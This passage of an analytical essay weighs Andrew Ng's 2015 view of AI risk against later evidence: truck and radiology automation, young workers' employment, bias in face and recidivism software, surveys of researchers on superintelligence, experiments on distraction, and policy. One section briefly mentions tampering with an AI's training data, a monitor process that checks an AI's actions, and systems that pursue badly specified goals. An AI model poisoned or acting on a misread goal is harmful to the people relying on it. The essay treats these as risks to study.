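Aurora had 30 trucks in February 2026. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reported that the company's chief executive told shareholders in late October to expect 200 by the end of the year and tens of thousands by the end of the decade. If each truck does the work of three drivers, because it can run without stopping for a driver to sleep, 200 trucks would replace 600 drivers, or fewer than one in 5,000 of those Ng was worried about. The company's earlier target was 30,000 trucks by 2030, which would replace 90,000 drivers, or about 2.6%. Aurora has an incentive to set optimistic targets because it sells shares, and its industry has missed most of its target dates.

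Paxton also writes that trucking companies are finding it harder to hire drivers because the hours are long and accreditation is expensive. So Ng's warning was at least ten years early, and drivers who heard it in 2015 could reasonably have ignored it, though a driver starting out in 2026 has more reason to take it seriously.

Ng did foresee part of the delay. He thought computer vision would struggle to tell a road worker's "stop" from "slow down", and suggested giving the worker a wireless beacon that a car could recognise. That would mean changing rules and roads to suit the machine. American regulators made a small change of this kind in 2026. The driver of a truck stopped on the shoulder must normally set out warning triangles, but an exemption now lets driverless trucks use warning beacons on the cab instead. Safety groups and an association of independent drivers objected, and the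 association's president said the exemption put tech profits ahead of safety and truckers' livelihoods.

Ng's five-year forecast for radiologists ended around 2022, and hospitals still train and employ them. He was right that programs would get good at reading images. But his rule of thumb applies to tasks, and a job usually includes many. A radiologist also decides which scan a patient needs, compares it with the patient's history, discusses it with other doctors and is responsible for the diagnosis.

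Even where AI speeds up the central task, employment depends on how much more of the work people want once it is cheaper. If a program lets each radiologist read twice as many scans, a hospital needs half as many radiologists if it orders the same number of scans, but still needs all of them if it orders twice as many. In his joke, Ng assumed something close to the first case.

### Young workers since 2022

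The most worrying evidence about jobs in 2026 concerns people starting office careers, a group Ng had not singled out. Much of it comes from Brynjolfsson, who had sided with Ng against LeCun. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how far language models could take over their tasks, divided them into five groups, and compared the groups' employment since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

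They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations has therefore fallen by 19% since November 2022 relative to that of their peers. A year earlier, the relative fall was 15%. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

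Firms mostly created the gap by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The gap is largest in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, and employment is flat or rising where they use it as an aid. One of the occupations, customer service, is close to an item on Ng's list. In a chart from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, employment of older customer service representatives held steady or grew while employment of the youngest fell.

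According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed the gap on interest rates instead. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked and remains when they allow for how sensitive each occupation is to rates.

The most serious rival explanation is remote work. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They noticed that the occupations most exposed to AI are mostly those that people can do from home. Software developers rank near the top on both measures, and electricians near the bottom. A researcher who looks only at AI may therefore blame it for an effect of remote work. Remote work could plausibly hurt beginners because they are harder to supervise and learn more slowly at a distance.

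Taken separately, high exposure to either AI or remote work predicts a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires who are junior. When Lambert and Schindler included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work stayed about the same, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often too small to distinguish from zero. They also found that firms and regions that had actually advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired fewer juniors. Temple University (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask similarly found lower earnings among new workers in remote-work occupations, and no consistent harm in those exposed to AI.

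Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their gap remains when they control for remote work. The two results conflict less directly than they seem to, because one study counts people on the payroll up to June 2026 and the other measures the junior share of hiring up to 2025. AI might also have begun to have a larger effect in the months that only the payroll study covers. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out large effects of AI on work.

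Timing is another problem for the AI explanation. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that the exposed occupations began to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. It also cites researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who found that advertisements for junior and senior roles in these occupations fell at similar rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that some of the divergence came earlier, around the pandemic. They argue that the exposed occupations had roughly returned to their pre-pandemic relative position by November 2022, so the later fall was new.

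They also acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they allow for education and is bigger in the ADP data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the same work, adds that the estimates which account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the calculation method. The researchers call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

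Studies from other places don't settle whether AI is harming workers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no relationship between AI and total employment. It also cites evidence that writers' monthly earnings on one online platform fell 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) lists studies that found declines among young workers in the United States and Sweden, and others that found nothing distinctive, and calls the matter unresolved.

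In 2015, Ng called unemployment the biggest challenge. Mass unemployment had not arrived by 2026, so LeCun has been right about that so far. Young people seem to be having a harder time entering occupations where AI can do most of the work. AI is probably part of the reason, but nobody yet knows how large a part.

### Paying people to study

Ng told strategy+business that he supported a guaranteed basic income for people who couldn't find jobs, provided that they kept studying. He told Higginbotham that Americans might not accept a basic income yet, and that the government could pay them to study instead. Ng was still chairman of Coursera, which would have gained from such a scheme, but he had founded the company partly because he believed in this kind of learning.

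Ng's scheme suits a 45-year-old truck driver who has lost his job to a machine better than it suits the young workers of 2026, most of whom have just finished studying and can't find firms that will hire them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers fell in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from a textbook. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and from mentors. More courses would mostly supply codified knowledge. If this pattern holds, a government would do better to pay firms to hire and train beginners, although the studies above don't test that policy or Ng's.

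### How skewed data produces skewed errors

Giannandrea was worried about bias, a harm that already existed. In October 2017 he told MIT Technology Review that systems trained on biased data "will be biased", and that developers should be open about their training data and look for hidden biases in it. He said he wouldn't trust a system for medical decisions if its seller couldn't explain how it worked or what data had gone into it. The magazine noted that Google was itself selling AI tools that people without much expertise could use, which might let more bias into AI systems.

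A program can become less accurate for a minority group even if nobody involved is prejudiced, because training adjusts it to make fewer mistakes in total, regardless of whom they affect. Suppose it learns from 1,000 photographs, 900 of lighter-skinned people and 100 of darker-skinned people. An adjustment that corrects ten mistakes in the larger group and adds five in the smaller one reduces the total by five, so the program keeps it. The error rate falls by about one percentage point for lighter-skinned people and rises by five for darker-skinned people.

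A skewed test can then hide the result. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined two collections of photographs that researchers used to measure how well programs analyse faces. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. A hypothetical program that misclassifies 1% of lighter-skinned faces and 20% of darker-skinned ones would have an error rate of only 3.6% on the second collection, compared with 10.5% on a collection with equal numbers of each.

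Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new collection of faces, balanced by gender and skin type, and used it to test three commercial programs that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. They classified skin type using a scale from dermatology. The programs did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

This is strong evidence for Giannandrea's claim that the harm was real, and somewhat weaker evidence for his explanation. A test of a finished product shows how often it fails, but not why, and poor lighting or camera settings could contribute along with skewed training data. The figures also describe products on sale in 2018, so they don't measure how often today's programs misclassify faces. Measuring that would require repeating the test and reporting the results for each group separately.

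Socher wrote about the same problem in Fortune (2018), three months after Giannandrea. He listed hiring, loan applications, judicial review and medical decisions as areas where biased training data could do harm, and he blamed the lack of diversity among AI researchers as well as the data. Mitchell (2018), a technology investor, gives a notorious example in the column *Biased Data the Real Danger of AI*. Google's photo software labelled pictures of black people as gorillas, which Mitchell attributes to too few examples of minorities in training.

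Some bias doesn't come from a shortage of examples. Some American judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high risk far more often than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, disputed the findings but kept the algorithm secret.

Such a gap can appear even when a program's high-risk labels are correct equally often for both groups. In an invented example, two groups have 100 people each, and 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second will reoffend. The program labels 50 people in the first group as high risk and is right about 40 of them. It labels 20 in the second and is right about 16, so its labels are correct 80% of the time in both groups. But among people who won't reoffend, it wrongly labels 10 out of 50 in the first group (20%) and 4 out of 80 in the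 second (5%).

More data won't remove that difference, because it comes from the groups' different rates of reoffending, which may reflect how the police treat each group. Whether such a program is malfunctioning depends on which kind of fairness a court wants, so better engineering alone can't fix it.

### Bugs, attacks and the Sorcerer's Apprentice

The fullest list of ways narrow systems can go wrong appeared two years before Giannandrea's interview. In *Rise of Concerns About AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) named five near-term risks and urged computer scientists to concentrate on them. These risks were becoming important because people were starting to let AI make high-stakes decisions.

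Dietterich and Horvitz began with ordinary programming errors. They wanted AI to be tested as carefully as engineers test the software in autopilots, but they admitted that it was hard to guarantee the behaviour of a system that had learned from data, which may meet a situation nobody foresaw. In a video accompanying their article, Dietterich gave the example of a program that recommends treatments and meets a patient with a new disease. One remedy they suggested was a second process that monitors the first, checks its actions against what the designers intended, and raises an alarm if they differ.

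The next problem they named was cyberattacks. Criminals can attack AI like any other software, but they can also make it behave as they wish by tampering with the data it learns from.

Dietterich and Horvitz named their third risk after the story of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods. A passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible doesn't want it to drive at 125 miles an hour. They thought an AI system should work out what people mean, and stop to ask when it isn't sure. They added that many frightening stories about superintelligence are variations on this theme. Bostrom worried about the same problem of badly specified goals, but this example involves a machine that could have been on the road within a few years. That makes it hard to separate nearer problems from the long-term risk.

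The fourth risk arises when people and machines share control. Some airline accidents happened when pilots took over from an autopilot without understanding what the aircraft was doing. A person who hasn't been paying attention can make a bad decision in the first few seconds after taking over. A more reliable machine may make this worse because it gives the person less reason to pay attention.

Only the last risk they named, the effect of automation on jobs and the distribution of wealth, overlaps with Ng's main concern. They thought automation had at least partly caused the growing gap between national income per person and the median wage. Unlike Ng, they called for more research on how people might lose control of a superintelligence, even if the risk was very small and far in the future.

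Ng knew that narrow systems made mistakes. The road worker's hand signals are an example, and he told the audience at the 2017 dinner that the difference between 95% and 99% accuracy in speech recognition was enormous. But he spoke of such errors as engineering problems on the way to a good product, not as a reason to worry about AI.

### News feeds that work too well

A commenter on Mitchell's column about biased data signed as Joanna Bryson and said she had written the *Science* paper on the subject. She argued that deliberate misuse of AI, for instance to change the result of an election, was a bigger threat than bias. Her comment is dated 21 March 2018, during the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data.

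François Chollet, a deep-learning researcher at Google, made a similar argument that month. In Twitter posts quoted by VentureBeat, he described Facebook as a company that built detailed psychological profiles of more than two billion people, ran large experiments in manipulating behaviour, and wanted the best AI in the world. "Personally, it really scares me," he wrote, and he asked people working in AI not to help. On 28 March he published the essay *What Worries Me About AI*. His website summarises it as a call for developers not to use AI to manipulate their users, and to give it to users as a tool for gaining more control over their circumstances.

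A news feed can mislead people without anyone intending it to. A researcher quoted by Nautilus explained that ranking programs are built to predict what each person will find engaging, based partly on what is popular. If a false story appeals to people with certain opinions, they click on it. Their friends tend to have similar opinions, so the program shows them the story too, and they are more likely than average to believe it. The program is working as designed at every step. Chollet's main fear was deliberate manipulation, which would use the same machinery.

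Chollet worked for one of Facebook's largest competitors, and the researcher in Nautilus included search engines in the explanation. Chollet replied in effect that Facebook was unique because its whole product was a feed that nobody outside the company could inspect. LeCun told Russell in 2019 that Facebook had stopped choosing posts to maximise clicks several years earlier. If so, it had changed the feed's goal, which is the only kind of fix that helps when a system does harm by achieving the goal it was given.

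## Did most AI researchers agree?

In 2015 the argument was mostly about who was on which side, though famous people are a poor guide to what a whole field thinks. Scott Alexander responded to another writer's list of names with his own in the Slate Star Codex essay *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He included only respected scientists at large companies and full professors with many highly cited papers. Each also had to have made several strong statements about extreme risk from superintelligence or its early arrival.

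A list like this shows that some serious researchers were worried, but not what share of the field they made up. Alexander didn't think the rival lists reflected a real controversy, arguing that the two camps differed less than the press implied. Surveys of AI researchers are one way to check this.

### Etzioni's poll of March 2016

Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, objected to Bostrom's use of surveys and ran a poll of his own. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent his poll to 193 of its fellows, researchers with long records of important work. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked one question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

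| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

That September Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review under a headline saying experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that people who put superintelligence that far off saw no threat.

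Stuart Russell was one of the 54 fellows who chose "more than 25 years." In their reply, Dafoe and Russell complained that Etzioni had never asked whether superintelligence would be dangerous. Fellows could fear it or look forward to it regardless of when they expected it. Dafoe and Russell added that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

The survey answer "more than 25 years" covers both 2045 and the year 3000, so Ng, who spoke of hundreds of years, could have chosen it, and so could Russell.

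Dafoe and Russell were less careful with the evidence on their own side. They wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and that more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity. The survey, reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Walsh points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents came from the most cited hundred, so "more than half" of them could be as few as 15 people.

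The two surveys agree well on dates. Müller and Bostrom's typical respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040 to 2050 and expected superintelligence less than 30 years after that. Someone who held that view in March 2016 would most naturally have answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey.

Etzioni responded in November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that he and his critics agreed on the need for data. He didn't defend the inference that superintelligence is no threat because it is far off. He had rejected that inference himself when he told Inverse that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI over a period of 50 or 100 years or more. His position was that the risk was not urgent, a much milder claim than his headline.

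### What researchers made of Russell's argument

A better survey was already complete by then. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers in May and June 2016. All had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 (21%) replied. Neither the organisers, who included Dafoe, nor the funders, who included the Future of Life Institute, were neutral.

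Grace and colleagues asked about "high-level machine intelligence", a demanding form of human-level AI that is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10% chance of this within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45, or by 2061.

Respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, and the typical respondent was hopeful. The median answers were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

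Two later questions in the survey are the most useful for judging the Mars comparison. Respondents read an excerpt from Russell's argument about highly advanced AI whose goals don't match people's, then said whether it pointed at an important problem and how valuable it was to work on that problem now. The table lists the answers to each question from lowest to highest.

| Does the argument point at an important problem? | Share | Value of working on it now, compared with other problems in the field | Share |
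|---|---|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | 11% | Much less valuable | 22% |
| No, not an important problem | 19% | Less valuable | 41% |
| Yes, moderately important | 31% | As valuable | 28% |
| Yes, important | 34% | More valuable | 7% |
| Yes, among the most important in the field | 5% | Much more valuable | 1.4% |

Only 11% of respondents thought the problem Russell described wasn't real, and 70% thought it was at least moderately important. Yet 63% thought that work on it was less valuable at the time than work on other problems. If the same people answered both questions, at least 33% must have held both views, because 70% and 63% add up to 133%.

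Many of them presumably thought there was plenty of time, but the survey had no question about their reasons. Someone who calls a problem "moderately important" may think most other problems matter more, both now and later. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain much, since 33% thought the problem was harder than others in the field and 26% thought it was easier.

Expectations of gradual progress may explain more. The median respondent saw only a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people at everything within two years of reaching high-level machine intelligence. Half thought the argument for such an "intelligence explosion" was probably wrong. People who expect to see trouble coming, as Hanson did, have less reason to start early.

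In 2016, most of these researchers agreed with Ng about priorities. Only about 8% thought work on Russell's problem was more valuable than other work in the field. But few would have agreed that the danger was a phantom, if he meant that literally. Alexander was right that the camps were closer than the headlines suggested, since few researchers flatly denied the danger and Bostrom had never claimed that superintelligence was imminent. They did still disagree about what to do.

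In the same survey, 47% said society should prioritise AI safety research more than it did at the time, and 11% said less. This is compatible with the 63%, because respondents were comparing with the existing amount of safety research, not with other topics. There was very little of it in 2016, so a person could want it doubled and still rank it below most of machine learning.

### What changed by December 2024

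AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated the earlier survey with few changes to the questions. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed a much larger group in 2023 and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The figures below for that round come from a press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

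| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The first date barely changed between 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019 that gave 2060. The first date then moved 12 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, with ChatGPT released in between, and another five years earlier in the next round. Respondents in 2016 had put such machines 45 years away, but by the end of 2024 the estimate was 18 years. For anyone who had set the problem aside in 2016 purely because it was distant, the expected wait had fallen by more than half.

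Estimates of the danger rose less. The mean probability researchers gave that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" went from 16.2% in 2023 to 18.3% in 2024. The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but many people answer such questions with round numbers like these, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few people change their minds. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If only 49% had, the median would have been below 10%.

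Support for safety research grew more clearly. In 2016, 47% of respondents wanted it prioritised more. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported 68%, and the December 2024 survey reported 72%. Some of this support was for work on problems other than superintelligence. The 2021 paper defined safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so someone concerned about biased data, as Giannandrea was, could have answered yes.

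Most researchers were still more worried about nearer problems. Asked in 2024 about the next thirty years, 83% said that AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% were as worried about dangerous groups obtaining tools such as engineered viruses, about authoritarian governments controlling their populations, and about growing inequality. Fewer, 46%, were as worried about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers could name any concern, and only 3% named existential risk as their main one.

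That last figure is consistent with the 10% median, because a person may think there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe some day and still mention deepfakes when asked what worries them most. But the figure suggests that many researchers in the 2020s still had roughly the priorities Ng had defended, though Ng himself would have put jobs first.

The researchers also did not agree on slowing down. When asked which pace of global AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Support for a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9%.

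### Who replies

In the last round of its survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 replies. The 51% who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparable were about 760 people, fewer than 4% of those invited. Any claim about the views of those who didn't reply is an inference.

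The inference would fail badly if worried people were much more likely to reply. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event began, their median answer to a slightly altered version of the extinction question was around 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The altered wording and the two years between the surveys may explain part of that gap, but a self-selected sample can clearly give a very different answer.

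Grace and colleagues took precautions against this in 2016. Their invitation didn't mention the subject of the survey, and they offered money for completing it. They also compared respondents with a random sample of those who hadn't replied. The respondents had about 40% fewer citations on average and two and a half years' less experience. Since neither citations nor experience predicted anyone's timeline, these differences probably didn't distort the dates much, but it is harder to be sure about the answers on risk.

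Bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Staff at the leading AI companies, who may have the most dramatic expectations, are probably under-represented in the latest round because their employers now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Even so, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks.

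### What a change of wording does

The last two columns of the table of survey dates should be almost identical. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation. Yet respondents in 2016 expected machines to reach "every occupation" 77 years after "every task", and respondents in 2024 expected a gap of 56 years. The organisers don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps "every occupation" makes people think of judges and priests, while "every task" makes them think of a list of tests.

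In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to be able to do every task in 30 years, but they did not expect their own job, AI researcher, to be automated for 109 years. For North Americans the figures were 74 and 124 years. Both groups' answers implied that machines able to do every task would still be unable to do AI research for decades.

Even the form of the answer affects the forecast. Some respondents gave the year by which they thought the chance would reach 50%, and others gave the chance that it would happen within, say, 25 years. Both forms express the same belief, but respondents who gave years put the date roughly 30% closer. Grace and colleagues knew of no evidence about which form is more accurate, so they averaged the two.

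Researchers in 2016 thought human-level AI was either 45 or 122 years away, depending on which of two nearly equivalent questions one reads, which makes it hard to rely on a single date. The estimates of extinction varied less with the wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered two questions about such outcomes, drawn from four wordings. Three wordings produced a median of 5% and one produced 10%.

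Consistent answers can still be wrong. A third of the respondents in 2016 said they had thought little or very little about when such machines would arrive, and knowing how to build a speech recogniser doesn't make someone good at forecasting. The organisers cited research in which political experts predicted worse than simple extrapolation. They hoped AI would be easier to predict, because progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular and averaging many guesses cancels some of the errors.

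### What a median leaves out

The combined forecast of 45 years is a poor guide to what researchers in most regions expected, and a worse one to individual opinions. The Asian group's forecast was 30 years, while the North American group's was 74. An American and a Chinese reporter who asked researchers in their own countries in 2016 would have formed very different ideas of the consensus.

Estimates of the chance of extinction vary even more. In December 2024 almost half of respondents put it below 10%, while 26% put it at 25% or more. It would be misleading to say that researchers "think there is a 10% chance", because they don't share a common estimate.

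They don't divide neatly into optimists and pessimists either. According to AI Impacts, 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. A journalist could truthfully quote the same person in one article on AI's promise and another on its dangers. This overlap is the best support for Alexander's view that the press had exaggerated the distance between the camps.

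Some researchers now give much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 researchers that Cybernews ran in early October 2026. Of these, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, and only 12.7% thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away, the answer two thirds of Etzioni's fellows had chosen ten years earlier. The sample is very small, and 52.4% of the researchers believed AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, which is close to what Ng had said.

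## Does worry about superintelligence draw attention from present harms?

In the 2016 survey, most researchers thought work on Russell's problem was less valuable at the time than other work in their field. Someone can believe that and still see no harm in other people doing the work. But Ng thought the worry itself did harm, because talk of superintelligence was making it harder to deal with job losses.

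McMillan reported that Ng, at a conference in San Francisco in January 2015, called talk of superintelligence "a distraction from the conversation about…serious issues". In his Quora answer, Ng wrote that fears of evil AI were leading policymakers to "misallocate resources". At Stanford in 2017 he said, in Lynch's paraphrase, that the hype was helping to "whitewash" job displacement, which Silicon Valley needed to own up to. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Baum (2016) quoted a similar complaint from Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, who called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

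Worry about superintelligence could draw attention from present harms in several ways. People who read about superintelligence might worry less about losing their jobs. Governments and donors might spend money on it that would otherwise have gone to retraining workers or testing programs for bias. Researchers might spend years on it that they would otherwise have spent on biased data. Any of these could happen without the others, and the evidence for each is different.

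### What alarming headlines do to readers

McMillan spoke to several people who had attended the Puerto Rico meeting. They agreed that AI raised both short-term and long-term issues, but he wrote that the long-term ones were "getting all the press". One reason may be that they make better stories. A scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said the wonderful stories in Bostrom's and Tegmark's books made this kind of danger very easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk might lie elsewhere.

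Even if superintelligence dominated the news, readers may still have cared about AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same style.

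The participants then rated different risks. In February they said how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given harm. Hoes and Gilardi thought this question might mix up the chance of a harm with its size, so in May they asked separately how likely the harm was within ten years and how significant it would be. In June they asked all three questions.

The headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about it. On a five-point scale, their ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe rose by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. If these headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

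| Rating of immediate harms | Month in 2024 | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
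| Impact if they happen | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just misses |
| Impact if they happen | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Six of the seven estimates are positive. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, and they accepted any result that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, they could expect to accept three or four.

Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports Ng, and it was probably due to chance. Such an effect is plausible, since a biased hiring program may look trivial to someone who has just read about extinction, but it didn't appear in June, when more people took part and each of them rated every statement instead of one.

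People also remained more worried about immediate harms than existential ones, and job losses were among the harms they found most pressing. Any attempt to use superintelligence to whitewash job losses in 2024 was therefore not working on them.

The experiments are good evidence about the effect of reading a few headlines, but Ng was complaining about a public conversation that had gone on for months. Participants could also rate every risk highly, whereas a newspaper's front page has limited space, so a story about superintelligence may displace one about biased software. Comparison with a control group that reads nothing can't show what readers lose when that happens. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but they based their published test of distraction on the ratings.

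Longer exposure can change minds too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a March 2026 evening event at Harvard, where Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a co-author of the paper, gave a talk followed by about 50 minutes of discussion and questions. Among the 89 people who answered the survey both before and after, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 points among those who had previously heard only a little about the subject. The survey didn't cover jobs or bias, so we don't know whether people became less worried about those problems.

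*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, still calls the distraction claim contested. It counts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as open questions.

### What the American government recommended in 2016

In October 2016, the same year as Ng's Quora answer, the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report followed five public workshops and 161 written responses. It discussed superintelligence in only a few paragraphs of its more than forty pages, and concluded that long-term concerns about it "should have little impact on current policy".

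The 2016 White House report "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence" gave much the same reason as Ng for focusing on nearer problems. It described AI as capable as a person as at least decades away, and very unlikely within 20 years. It advised the government to prepare for the speculative risks by dealing with existing security, privacy and safety problems, and by funding some research on more advanced systems.

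The rest of the document covers self-driving cars, drones, fairness in decisions about people, weapons and jobs. The council expected automation to hurt low-paid workers most and wanted policies to retrain them. The White House then published a second report entirely about automation and the economy. So while Ng was accusing policymakers of chasing a phantom, the American government was setting superintelligence aside and studying automation's effect on jobs, the problem he cared about most.

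That counts heavily against his claim, at least for one government in one year. It is weaker evidence about spending, because a policy report isn't a budget. Ng may also have had other leaders in mind, though he didn't name any. *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* criticizes the officials for the opposite mistake, arguing that they underestimated AI and so made weak recommendations about openness. Its author had published a book about superintelligent machines in 2002.

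The council also argued that the right near-term policies were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. If so, policymakers would misallocate little by taking the fears seriously. The council's argument was fair for measures such as testing systems carefully and watching for advances abroad. But some measures are worthwhile only if the fears are justified, and by 2024 politicians faced decisions about them.

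Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) recount in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest AI models but signed several others about present problems such as deepfakes. He was concerned that the vetoed bill would burden the state's AI companies and overlook smaller, specialised models that might prove just as disruptive.

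### Laws and money after ChatGPT

Policymakers paid far more attention to the long-term risk after ChatGPT was released. *Big bang, low bar* points out that the risk had been discussed in the White House and 10 Downing Street by November 2023, when the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In June of that year, the journal *Nature* had published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks.

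*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in Noema, argues that this attention affected policy. It cites American rules that required developers of large models to share technical information with the government, and a British taskforce, now part of the AI Security Institute, whose mandate centres on extreme risks. Even the European Union's AI Act, which does regulate present harms, has a section on risks expected from more general models. The essay concludes from these examples that political energy "clusters around future, speculative systems".

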